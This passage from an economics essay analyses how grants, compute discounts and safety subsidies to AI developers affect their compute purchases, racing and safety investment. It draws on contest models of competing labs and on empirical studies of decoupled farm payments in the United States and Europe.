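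Jensen saw debt as a remedy, because regular repayments leave managers with less cash to waste. Long contracts for compute might limit a lab's spare cash in the same way, although they also commit the lab to growth. Jensen also expected companies to lose more money when they diversify than when they expand in their own line of business. So if a lab's managers waste a grant, they may spend it on a new consumer product instead of a better model.

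His argument fits mature companies best. A later assessment of his work, *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, notes that firms at the stage of returning cash to shareholders dominate public stock markets by value and earnings. By contrast, a young lab that still needs investors' money has more projects than it can fund, and investors examine its plans each time it raises more.

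### Comparing a grant with a discount

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab buys 10 units of compute a year at $1 billion each, and a funder has $1 billion to support it. The funder can give the lab the money as a grant or use it to cut the price the lab pays for compute.

Take first a lab that can finance everything it wants. The grant adds nothing, as in the benchmark. The effect of the discount depends on the *elasticity* of the lab's demand, the percentage by which its purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5 and the lab pays w billion dollars per unit, it buys

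x = 10·w^(−1.5)

The funder pays the rest of the price, 1 − w, on every unit. To spend exactly $1 billion, it must choose w so that

(1 − w)·x = 1

The price that solves this is about $0.913 billion, a cut of 8.7 percent. At that price, the lab buys 11.47 units, 14.7 percent more than before.

Now suppose the lab has a fixed budget of $10 billion, can't borrow, and would buy more if it could. With the grant, it has $11 billion and buys 11 units. With a discount of 9.1 percent, its $10 billion also buys 11 units, and the funder again pays $1 billion. Both kinds of support increase the lab's purchases by 10 percent.

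This is because the full cost of the compute equals what the lab spends plus what the funder spends. The unconstrained lab responds to the grant by cutting its own spending by $1 billion, so its compute stays the same. It responds to the discount by raising its own spending by $0.47 billion, so its compute grows by more than the funder paid for. The lab with a fixed budget spends the same $10 billion in both cases, so its compute grows only by the $1 billion worth that the funder paid for.

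The discount's advantage for an unconstrained lab depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a $1 billion discount would add only 5.1 percent, because the lab would use much of it to cut its own spending. With an elasticity of 2, as in the benchmark lab, it would add 19.2 percent. In every case the discount adds more than the grant does for an unconstrained lab, but with an elasticity below 1 it adds less than either kind of support would for a lab on a fixed budget.

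Outside finance can raise both figures for a lab short of cash. Suppose the lab has $5 billion of its own, and outsiders will advance $0.5 billion toward each $1 billion unit because that is all its expected earnings can repay. The lab can then buy 10 units. A $1 billion grant raises that to 12, an increase of 20 percent. A discount of 8.3 percent has the same effect, because the lab then needs only about $0.417 billion of its own money per unit, and its $5 billion pays for 12. If outsiders instead match each dollar of the lab's own cash, the grant still adds 20 percent, but a discount worth $1 billion in total adds only 10 percent because it attracts no new outside money.

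The timing of payment also matters, because much linked support arrives late. For example, a company may claim a tax credit only after the year ends, and a prize is paid only after the work has succeeded. A lab with a fixed budget of $10 billion can't spend a refund it hasn't received, so it still buys 10 units this year. It can spend the refund next year, when the money works like a delayed grant. If a bank will advance 80 cents for each dollar of the expected refund, the lab can add 8 percent this year. The delay matters little to an unconstrained lab, which can borrow until the refund arrives.

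The table shows the increase in compute in the year of purchase.

| The lab's position | Grant | Discount at purchase | Refund after the year ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can finance all it wants, elasticity 1.5 | 0% | 14.7% | Just under 14.7% |
| Fixed budget, no borrowing | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Outsiders advance $0.5 billion per unit | 20% | 20% | 0% to 20%, depending on whether they also lend against the refund |

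If a developer can already finance what it wants, linked support therefore expands it more than a grant of equal cost. If the developer is short of money, a grant can expand it as much as linked support that arrives at the time of purchase, and more than linked support that arrives later.

### Small, temporary and compute grants

We assumed in the comparison that a lab could buy a little more compute with a little more money. But many projects have a minimum size, so a small grant often has no effect. Suppose 50 labs each want to start a training run like the $100 million one described earlier, for which the founders had to provide $50 million. The labs have $0, $1 million, $2 million and so on, up to $49 million. Giving each lab $1 million costs $50 million in total, but only the lab that had $49 million can then start its run. The other 49 labs are each $1 million closer but still don't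 have enough.

The funder could instead promise to pay $1 million to any lab as soon as it starts a run. The same lab would go ahead, and the funder would spend $1 million instead of $50 million because the other labs wouldn't collect. So linked support can be much cheaper than small grants even when every lab is short of money, as long as the money arrives on time. A single grant would work equally well if the funder knew which lab was $1 million short, but labs have a reason to claim that they are the one.

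A temporary grant can have a lasting effect on a constrained lab. In the training-run example, the founders put in $50 million and receive $70 million on average, so each dollar of the lab's own money becomes $1.40. If the lab can choose its scale and reinvests everything, a $1 grant supports $2 of investment in the first round and $2.80 on average in the second. Results vary widely around these averages because half of the runs fail and lose everything. The growth also stops once the lab has enough money to fund all its good projects. A temporary discount for an unconstrained lab may have less effect than it seems, because the lab can buy chips early at the lower price and buy fewer the next year.

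If a lab expects a grant every year, it may be able to borrow against the later payments. In *Three Essays on the Production Effects of Decoupled Payments*, Girante simulates a typical Kansas wheat farmer and finds that fixed payments similarly add to the farmer's collateral, which lets him plant more land. But the effect on a whole industry may be small and may fade. Bhaskar and Beghin describe a simulation by Roe, Somwaru and Diao of fixed American farm payments that continue forever. When farms had limited access to outside capital, the payments raised agricultural output by at most 0.18 percent. In the long run they had no effect, because capital moved between farming and other industries until returns were equal. A shortage of finance among AI labs might disappear in the same way if their profits attract enough investors, and later grants would then have less effect than early ones.

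Free compute is also as good as cash for a constrained lab if the lab would otherwise buy at least that much compute. Suppose each $100 of a lab's research needs $60 of compute and $40 of staff, and the lab has $20 million and no access to outside money. It spends $12 million on compute and $8 million on staff. If it receives $10 million of free compute, it buys another $8 million of compute and spends its remaining $12 million on staff. Its research grows from $20 million to $30 million, as it would with a $10 million cash grant.

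If the gift of compute is much larger, the lab won't have enough staff to use it all. With $60 million of free compute, the lab spends all its cash on staff, who can do $50 million of research. That research uses only $30 million of compute, and the other $30 million sits idle if the lab can't resell it. A $60 million cash grant would have supported $80 million of research. The lab could use the idle compute if an investor paid for more staff, or if it found a way to do the same research with fewer people. A discount on compute would not create this problem, because the lab would buy only as much as its staff could use.

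## Models of competing AI developers

A grant to one lab can also change what its competitors do. They may spend more to keep up, or decide they can no longer win, and either response can affect how much they invest in safety. Economists model this kind of rivalry as a *contest*, in which each competitor spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize, such as leadership of the AI market. Models of AI contests rarely include an unconditional grant, but researchers can often add one and work out its effect.

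### Performance, safety and a prize

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute at a price of r per unit and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that puts X_p units into performance achieves

p = B·X_p^β

where B is its productivity and β is how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. If the developer puts X_s units into safety, it achieves

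s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and α have the same roles as B and β. The last term is the *safety-performance tradeoff*, the degree to which a more capable system needs more safety compute to be equally safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

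A developer's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none does. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. A developer's average payoff is therefore

σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(X_s + X_p)

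Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve these equations algebraically, so they wrote a program that adjusts each developer's choices to the others' until no developer wants to change. They checked each of their four claims about the results at many combinations of parameters. They acknowledge that the claims are therefore observations about the model's behavior, not mathematically proven results.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

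Claim 1 is about identical developers who all pay the same price for compute. A higher price makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. The reason is that safety is proportional to

X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)

so a developer that multiplies all its compute by c multiplies its odds of safety by c^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. Odds of 9 to 1 would fall to 7.6 to 1, which lowers a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 90 to 88 percent. If θ is 0.5, doubling compute multiplies the odds by about 1.19 and raises the chance from 90 to 91 percent.

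It isn't clear which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues think a significant tradeoff is probably more likely, but they note much less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They also cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger. That finding concerns how chatbots respond to users, so it is weak evidence about systems that could cause a disaster.

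### A lump sum in the same model

All four claims concern the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues don't consider cash grants, but their payoff formula implies that an unconditional one would have no effect. As in the benchmark, a grant of G doesn't change the developer's choice, so its rivals have nothing to respond to. The benchmark result therefore also holds under competition, at least among developers that can afford all the compute they want. The paper's results on subsidies are not evidence about cash gifts to such developers.

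This inference assumes that the grant is still worth something after a disaster. If a disaster would make it worthless, the developer's payoff becomes

σ·q − (1 − σ)·(d + G) − r·(X_s + X_p) + G

The grant then works like a higher cost of disaster, which gives the developer more reason to invest in safety. But the effect would usually be small, because d and G are measured as fractions of the prize. If the prize is worth $100 billion, a $1 billion grant has the same effect as raising d by 0.01.

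### Developers with a spending limit

A lump sum does matter if a developer has less money than it wants to spend. Jensen and colleagues' model has no spending limit, but we can add one to a simplified version of their contest. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $400 million, performance is proportional to spending, and disasters can't happen. A lab that spends x million dollars against a rival that spends y wins with probability x/(x + y). Its next dollar raises its expected prize by 400y/(x + y)² dollars, so it stops when that equals 1, which gives

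x = √(400y) − y

Without budget limits, each lab spends $100 million. If one lab has only $25 million, it spends all of it, and its rival needs to spend only $75 million to have a 75 percent chance of winning. An $11 million grant lets the poorer lab spend $36 million, and the rival responds by raising its spending to $84 million.

The table compares this with a case in which the poorer lab gets four times as much performance from each dollar.

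| | Recipient spends | Rival spends | Recipient's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive, no grant | $25 million | $75 million | 25% |
| Equally productive, $11 million grant | $36 million | $84 million | 30% |
| Recipient four times as productive, no grant | $36 million | $96 million | 60% |
| Recipient four times as productive, $13 million grant | $49 million | $84 million | 70% |

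The recipient spends the whole grant whether it is behind or ahead, but its position affects how its rival responds. An extra dollar is worth most in a close contest, so the rival spends more when a weaker lab catches up and less when a stronger lab pulls further ahead. Which response is more common is an empirical question that economists have studied in races for drug patents.

A grant to the weaker lab can improve the best system in the industry even if the recipient never takes the lead. In the equal-productivity case, the rival's performance rises by 12 percent because it spends more to stay ahead. This wouldn't happen if the rival were already at its own spending limit. The increase would be larger if the grant attracted outside money through the financing multiplier, because the recipient would catch up further. Once the recipient has $100 million of its own, further grants have no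 effect on either lab.

A spending limit also makes Claim 1 relevant to grants, because a lab on a fixed budget buys more compute whether it receives cash or pays a lower price. Suppose two identical labs are both at their limits, would lose only the prize in a disaster, and each have 9 to 1 odds of safety. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, each lab does best by putting 22 percent of its compute into safety. If a funder doubled both budgets and the labs kept the same split, each lab's odds would fall to 7.6 to 1. But the labs respond to the greater danger by raising the safety share to about 25 percent, so the odds fall only to 8.1 to 1. The chance that neither lab causes a disaster falls from 81 to 79 percent. With θ at 0.5, that chance would rise to 83 percent.

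### Helping only one developer

Claim 2 is that a funder can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one developer cheap enough compute. With a large enough advantage, the recipient no longer has to worry about losing, so it can put much of its compute into safety. But a smaller discount can make a disaster more likely. In the example Jensen and colleagues plot, one developer pays a fixed price while the other's price falls toward zero. Unless θ is low, safety gets worse at first and improves only when the discount is very large.

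The claim depends on three conditions. Developers must lose something besides the prize in a disaster. The prize must be fixed, so that performance determines who wins but not how much the winner gets. Otherwise the recipient would still gain from better performance after its rivals had fallen far behind. Finally, developers must be unable to enter or leave the contest, whereas in reality a subsidised leader that slowed down to work on safety might attract new competitors.

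An unconditional cash grant can't produce this result for a developer that already buys all the compute it wants, because it still pays full price for each additional unit. A very large grant of compute that the developer can't resell might, because additional units are then free, but a grant that is too small could make things worse.

Jensen and colleagues also asked which developer a funder should help if it can't afford such a large subsidy. In Claim 3, one developer is more productive than the other. When θ is low, and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive one is better for safety, because both are willing to invest in safety and helping the more productive one would push the other to invest less in it. When θ is high, helping the more productive developer is better, because it relieves the pressure on that developer. But in their example with a half-price subsidy,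 giving no subsidy is safest when θ is very high.

Claim 4 concerns developers who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. If the disagreement is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the developer who thinks safety is hard. This fits the common intuition that funders should support careful labs. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, and the claim fails when any developer can cause a disaster.

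The intuition that subsidies should go to the more careful developer fails even more often if "careful" means that the developer expects to lose more from a disaster. Subsidising this developer can lead its rival to cut corners, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that with its own safety spending. Subsidising the less careful developer can relieve the pressure on it, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to keep up. For many parameter values, subsidising the less careful developer is therefore the better choice. These results would apply to unconditional grants only if the recipient is short of money or receives more compute than it would otherwise buy.

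### From compute to the pace of progress

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes the square-root rule from an earlier paper on safety research and applies it to competing labs, over a period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute, K, among customers, capability research and safety research. If x is the share that goes to capability research, the pace of progress is

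φ·(x·K)^0.5

where φ rises with capability, since better systems help with research. At unchanged shares, 10 percent more compute therefore raises the pace by about 5 percent.

In Gan's scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period. Under the formula, a lab that has 10 percent more compute throughout and keeps the same shares would take about 17.5 months. But compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a fixed gift soon becomes a small part of the total. A fixed gift equal to a tenth of the lab's starting compute shortens the period by only about six days.

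A lab might also respond to a grant by changing how it splits its compute between research and customers. Gan doesn't analyse grants, but the labs in the model care only about when they arrive, whether a catastrophe happens and who wins the prize, so they get no benefit from serving customers. A lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into research could have put in more, so it already does as much research as it wants. If a grant gave it 10 percent more compute, it would cut its research share to about 45 percent, use all the added compute for customers and arrive on the same date.

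This model omits the revenue that real labs give up when they move chips from serving customers to research. A lab that faces this tradeoff would probably use some of a gift for research. If the square-root rule holds, a 10 percent increase in compute could therefore plausibly increase the pace by between zero and 5 percent. The upper end fits labs that already put as much compute as they can into research.

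Gan's main result is that a rule limiting the share of compute each lab puts into research would lengthen the period from 18 to 69 months. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to put half of their compute into research. Under these assumptions, a period of 69 months would maximise the labs' combined payoff. The scenario also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which falls to 6 percent under the rule.

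Competition accounts for most of the difference. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's chance of winning unless all the other labs also arrive a month earlier. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Under the common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, whereas a racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points.

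Cash could slow this race if labs kept it and expected to lose it in a catastrophe. In the model, a catastrophe would destroy the value each lab has apart from the prize, and savings would add to that value. Gan's calculations imply that tripling it at every lab would cut the research share from 50 to about 8 percent. But that would take a grant to each lab worth twice its existing value, far more than donors are likely to give.

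If a grant makes one lab faster, its rivals' response depends on the prize and the number of labs. When the labs are nearly level, Gan's formula implies that rivals speed up if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times each lab's other value, where N is the number of labs. With two labs the rival always speeds up, while with four the prize must be more than eight times the other value. In the three-lab scenario the prize is exactly at the threshold of three times the other value, so a small change in one lab's speed has no effect on the others.

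Larger changes at one lab do affect its rivals. If one lab cuts its research share almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The resulting reduction in catastrophe risk is only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. A grant that allowed one careful lab to slow down would therefore be a poor substitute for a common rule.

### More resources or more competitors

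*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to modeling a grant that a lab must use. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the model's expected arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. This result is stronger than the one for the benchmark lab, which could keep a grant as profit. The model fits a lab that is short of resources better than one that already has all it wants.

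In this model, faster arrival of AGI doesn't always make catastrophe more likely, because the effect of extra resources on that risk changes direction at a critical market size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they raced.

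According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, extra resources may make AI safer when there are few competitors, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests combining support for developers with limits on their number. In the model, a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances, because it could lead private firms to be more cautious.

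A grant that rescues a failing lab increases the number of competitors, which can matter more than the money. In Gan's scenario, two racing labs put 11 percent of their compute into research and take about 28 months. Three labs put in 50 percent and take 18 months. Four labs put in the maximum of 95 percent and take less than 15 months. The estimated chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

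These figures assume that each lab brings its own compute and that adding labs doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each lab instead adds its own danger, research shares can fall as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, because each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed.

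### When labs can choose restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can avoid a race even without a rule against it. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. If the more capable system gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Development has no direct cost in this model, so it includes no price that a subsidy could lower or budget that a grant could increase. Support could still matter if it changed the firms' maximum speed or how fast safety knowledge advances.

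Suppose the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Write v for the maximum speed, g for the speed of safety knowledge, a for how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and b for how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Two level firms can sustain restraint, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge, if the risk is at least

(v − g)·(a − b)

Racing at maximum speed can also sustain itself if the risk is at most

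(v − g)·a

Between these two values, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would prefer restraint, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well.

Fudenberg and Koh set v = 1, but the same reasoning works for other values. The table uses a = 2, b = 1 and a risk of 0.9.

| Maximum speed | Speed of safety knowledge | Restraint needs a risk of at least | Racing needs a risk of at most | Possible outcomes |
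|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Restraint |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Racing |

A compute grant that lets both firms go faster can therefore cause them to race when they would otherwise have held back, even though neither has to use its new maximum speed. Each firm gains more from breaking away, so the same risk no longer deters it. Funding safety research that both firms can use has the opposite effect. A small grant would usually change the outcome only if the firms were already near one of the thresholds.

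### Subsidies for safety

Funders can also pay developers to be safe. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, Han and colleagues (2021) compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. They found that both reduced risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes could lead to overregulation and too little innovation. The subsidies are conditional, since developers have to behave safely to receive them. The model also leaves out competition between countries, which might make governments reluctant to tax their own developers.

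*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows why this kind of condition matters. In its model, companies build products on a provider's AI system and buy data to train it to be safer. Each company's target for total safety training depends on the cost of the next piece of data. When the provider does more safety training, companies buy less data, although total safety training doesn't fall.

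The same formula implies that a donor's gift of data would displace a company's own purchases, much as earmarked compute can displace a lab's own safety spending. A subsidy that halved the price of data would raise the company's target for total data by about 59 percent if the chance of an accident is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. But if the provider already does so much training that companies buy no data, only a subsidy to the provider would increase the total. The model covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

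## Studies of farm payments separated from production

Theory does not determine the size of these effects. Economists have tried to measure them in American farming and in the European Union, which introduced decoupled payments in 2005. Their estimates range from zero to almost as large as the payments' critics feared, mainly because farms that receive more money also differ in other ways.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

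The government pays by land, so a farmer who rents a qualifying field also collects the payments attached to it. She then has more land and larger payments than her neighbor, even if the money didn't influence her decision to expand. Similarly, fertile regions receive large payments today because their past harvests were large, and they would probably have large harvests today without any payments.

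Weber and Key (2011), in *How Much Do Decoupled Payments Affect Production?*, describe several other obstacles. Nearly every eligible farmer joined the American programme, so there were few farmers outside it to compare them with. Policy also changed across the whole country at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of changes in prices and technology. The most detailed farm survey samples different farms each year, so researchers can't use it to follow one farm over time. Esposti (2026) notes a similar problem in Europe, where complex policies and a lack of experiments often make the standard methods for finding causes unworkable.

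### The soybean test

Weber and Key used the 2002 farm act to avoid these problems. The act extended payments to soybeans and other oilseeds, which the 1996 payments had excluded. The new payments, 44 cents a bushel for soybeans, were based on what each farm had grown between 1998 and 2002. Areas that had grown many oilseeds therefore gained more than similar areas that had grown few, and what farmers planted in 2007 could not affect the size of the gain.

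Economists call a variable like past oilseed production an *instrument* because it affects the payments but should affect later harvests only through them. Weber and Key used it to predict how much payments in each area would change between 2002 and 2007, then checked whether harvests grew more where the predicted increases were larger. The prediction leaves out any rise in payments that came from farmers acquiring more land.

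The study used the national farm censuses of 1997, 2002 and 2007. Its sample covered 6,634 ZIP codes, which produced 81 percent of the national output of the supported crops by value. It valued every harvest at 2002 prices so that a rise in crop prices would not count as a rise in output. It also controlled for each area's earlier output, available land, corn yields, farm sizes and farmers' ages.

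The table shows the estimated elasticities, which here are the percentage changes in output or cropland when payments rise by 1 percent. The Heartland is a grain-growing region covering Iowa, Illinois, Indiana and parts of neighboring states.

| | Ordinary comparison | Instrument: oilseeds in 1997 and 2002 | Instrument: oilseeds in 1992 and 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop output, national | 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
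| Cropland harvested, national | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Crop output, Heartland | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Cropland harvested, Heartland | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The ordinary comparison suggests that 10 percent more money brings 2 percent more output, but none of the four national estimates that use the instrument is distinguishable from zero. In the journal version, Weber and Key (2012) also concluded that payments had "little effect on aggregate production".

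The Heartland results are less conclusive. The effect on cropland is clearly positive when the older oilseed figures are the instrument. But when Weber and Key used the original instrument and controlled for each area's output in 1992, the effect on crop output fell to zero and the effect on cropland was no longer distinguishable from zero. They suggest that payments may have mattered more in the Heartland because its ethanol plants raised local grain prices, which gave farmers a reason to spend the money on expansion.

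The method would fail if soybean areas had been growing at a different pace for other reasons. To check, Weber and Key looked at 1992 to 2002, when payments were only weakly related to past oilseed production. The differences they found would change the main estimates by 0.07 at most.

Even so, the study rules out less than it seems to. In 2002, farms in the average ZIP code in the sample grew $4.9 million of supported crops and received about $450,000 in payments, or about 9 percent of the crops' value. At that ratio, an elasticity of 0.20 would mean that each dollar of payments led to more than $2 of additional crops, which is hard to believe. The margin of error for the national estimate of crop output reaches up to an elasticity of about 0.03, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of about 30 cents of additional crops per dollar.

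But an ordinary price subsidy might have had no larger effect. If farmers raise output by 0.3 percent when their revenue per unit rises by 1 percent, doubling a price subsidy worth 9 percent of the crops' value would raise output by less than 3 percent, also an elasticity of about 0.03. So Weber and Key's results are good evidence against very large effects, but they can't show whether a fixed payment raises output less than a price subsidy of the same size.

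### Estimates from individual farms

Studies of individual farms usually find a small positive effect. In *Are “Decoupled” Farm Program Payments Really Decoupled?*, Goodwin and Mishra (2004) examined 4,121 commercial farms in the Corn Belt from 1998 to 2001. They estimated acreage elasticities of 0.03 for corn, 0.02 for soybeans and 0.04 for wheat, so doubling the payments would add 2 to 4 percent to the land under these crops. They warned that the true effect may be smaller, because a farm that suited corn when the government set its payments probably still does.

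Goodwin and Mishra also tested whether heavily indebted farms responded more strongly to the payments, as they should if payments work by relieving a shortage of finance. They found no real difference. Farms with larger payments also did not buy more land.

Key and Roberts (2008), in *Do Decoupled Payments Stimulate Production?*, compared 30,052 Iowa farms operating in both 1997 and 2002. They matched farms that received high payments per acre ($54 on average) with similar farms that received low payments ($16 on average). Much of this difference came from luck, because the payments depended on yields in the early 1980s, which varied with the weather. Over five years, the high-payment farms increased their acreage of supported crops by 13 to 17 acres more than the others, or 5 to 7 percent.

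That implies an elasticity of 0.022 to 0.027, so a 10 percent rise in payments would increase acreage by about 0.25 percent. (The paper gives this as 2.2 to 2.7 percent, ten times too high.) The elasticity falls to about 0.015 when the acreage includes soybeans, which many farmers grow in rotation with corn. Even 0.015 may be too high, because a farm that happened to plant few supported acres in 1997 would have had high payments per acre that year and would probably have planted more later anyway.

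O'Donoghue and Whitaker (2010) found a far larger effect. They also used the 2002 change in the law, which raised payments to the average farm in their sample by about 40 percent. According to Weber and Key, acreage then rose by 9 to 16 percent, an elasticity of 0.23 to 0.40. But O'Donoghue and Whitaker had a small sample and had to compare groups of similar farms instead of following the same ones. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the size of the payments. If payments were worth 9 percent of a farm's crops, as in Weber and Key's sample, a 40 percent increase would add less than 4 percent to its income from those crops, which would give farmers little reason to expand their acreage by 9 to 16 percent.

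Serra, Goodwin and Featherstone (2011) reported the smallest estimate. They found that Kansas farmers became less averse to risk as they grew richer, but that the resulting elasticity of output with respect to payments was only 0.00043, so doubling the payments would raise output by about 0.04 percent. If the effects in the Corn Belt and Iowa are real, greater tolerance of risk can't explain much of them.

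Another explanation is that many farmers enjoy farming. A farmer who works part-time in town to pay the bills can use a fixed payment to quit that job and spend the hours on her land. Weber and Key cite several studies in which farmers with larger payments worked less off the farm and more on it. A researcher who takes consulting work to support a small AI lab might respond to a grant similarly.

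### Why single farms can grow while the total does not

Suppose a county has 20 farms of 500 acres each, and ten of them start receiving large payments. Those ten expand to 600 acres each by taking over the land of two unpaid farmers who retire. A researcher who compares the 18 surviving farms will find that the paid farms are 20 percent larger than the unpaid ones, even though the county still has 10,000 acres of crops.

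Many farm-level studies include only farms that survived. Of the Iowa farms that met Key and Roberts's size requirement in 1997, about a third had gone by 2002, and the study does not count the land they gave up. Key and Roberts say their results can't show what happened to total acreage. They add that if many farms plant more, crop prices fall, which discourages further planting.

New farmers also gain less than established ones, whose land rises in value with the payments. Weber and Key point out that a farmer who enters later pays for the subsidy through a higher rent or purchase price, which leaves less money for seed and equipment. A study of existing farms measures the owners' gain but not this loss to new farmers.

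Weber and Key's own figures fit this account. In the ordinary comparison, the elasticity of crop output was 0.20 across ZIP codes but only 0.01 across counties. If farmers with large payments take over land in the next ZIP code, output rises in one ZIP code and falls in the other, but the county's total stays the same. Other differences between the two samples could also explain part of the lower county figure.

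### Simulations of the whole farm economy

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Effects of Decoupled Farm Payments on Aggregate Agricultural Supply* uses a computer model of the American economy to simulate giving farm households $6 billion a year indefinitely, roughly what the government paid in 1997. In the model, farm output didn't change in the short or long run. The households consumed 0.8 percent more, and farmland rose in value by about 8 percent.

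The zero effect on output follows from the benchmark's assumption that capital and labor markets work efficiently. The simulation therefore shows what the benchmark implies for a whole economy, but it doesn't test whether real farmers behave that way.

In the second simulation, farmers invest in agriculture all the money left after taxes and household consumption, as they might if they were short of credit. Output rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent over the first 15 years, and by less after that, because the additional investment lowered the return on farm capital. By comparison, the government's marketing loans, which in effect guarantee a minimum price for each bushel, cost between $5 billion and a little over $8 billion a year and raised acreage by 1 to 2 percent. So even under this extreme assumption, fixed payments had perhaps a tenth of the effect of price support that cost about the same.

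A model that lets farms open and close can reverse this ranking. Devadoss, Gibson and Luckstead (2016), in *The Impact of Agricultural Subsidies on the Corn Market with Farm Heterogeneity*, simulated the American corn market with farms that differ in productivity. Fixed payments distorted output more than price supports of equal size, and only the fixed payments lowered average productivity. This agrees with Chau and de Gorter's argument that a lump sum can keep farms in business that would close under a price subsidy.

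### Comparing payments dollar for dollar

An elasticity can be small simply because the payment is small. If a payment equals 5 percent of a farm's sales, doubling it gives the farmer only 5 percent more money. Gerlt, Thompson and Dewbre (2019), in *So Many Articles and So Few Comparisons*, therefore compare programmes by a *coupling ratio*:

coupling ratio = (extra output per dollar of payment) / (extra output per dollar of market revenue)

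A ratio of 0 means that a dollar of payment has no effect on output, and a ratio of 1 means that it has the same effect as a dollar earned from sales. The table shows the ratios that the University of Missouri uses in its model of American farming.

| Programme | What the payment depends on | Coupling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direct payments | Past plantings and yields | 0.05 |
| Average Crop Revenue Election | Past yields, plus current plantings, yields and prices | 0.20 |
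| Counter-cyclical payments and Price Loss Coverage | Past plantings and yields, plus current prices | 0.25 |
| Agriculture Risk Coverage | Past plantings, plus current county yields and prices | 0.25 |
| Crop insurance subsidies | Current plantings and prices, plus past yields | 0.75 |
| Marketing loans | Current plantings, yields and local prices | 1.00 |

On these figures, $1 billion of fixed payments affects output as much as $50 million of sales. If the government pays the $1 billion only when prices are low, the effect is five times as large, even though farmers still don't have to plant anything to collect it.

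But these ratios are the modellers' assumptions. When Gerlt and colleagues calculated ratios from published studies, the results varied widely. Serra and colleagues' earlier work on Kansas farms implies a ratio of 0.003. Goodwin and Mishra's estimates imply about 4.3, which would give a fixed dollar about four times the effect of a dollar from sales. Weber and Key's estimates imply about −5, which would mean that payments strongly reduce planting.

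The ratio of 4.3 for Goodwin and Mishra is surprising because they described the effect of the payments as small. Fixed payments in their sample averaged about $14 an acre, while an acre of corn or soybeans brought in roughly $300. On an 800-acre farm, an additional dollar of payments per acre was associated with 2 more acres, but an additional dollar of sales per acre was associated with only about half an acre. The elasticity is low only because the payments were small. A dollar from sales should have the larger effect, since it rewards production as well as making the farmer richer, so a ratio of 4.3 is hard to believe. The upward bias that Goodwin and Mishra warned about probably explains part of it. They also found that corn planting hardly responded to prices in those years, which raises the ratio by lowering its denominator.

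Gerlt and colleagues then tested which ratios best predicted American plantings of corn, soybeans and wheat between 1996 and 2018. Raising the ratio for fixed payments from 0.05 to about 4 increased the average squared error by 7 percent. However, the most accurate predictions came from applying an absurd ratio of −5 to several programmes at once, which reduced the error by 13 percent. The test is inconclusive because it covers only 23 years, and Gerlt and colleagues call their work preliminary.

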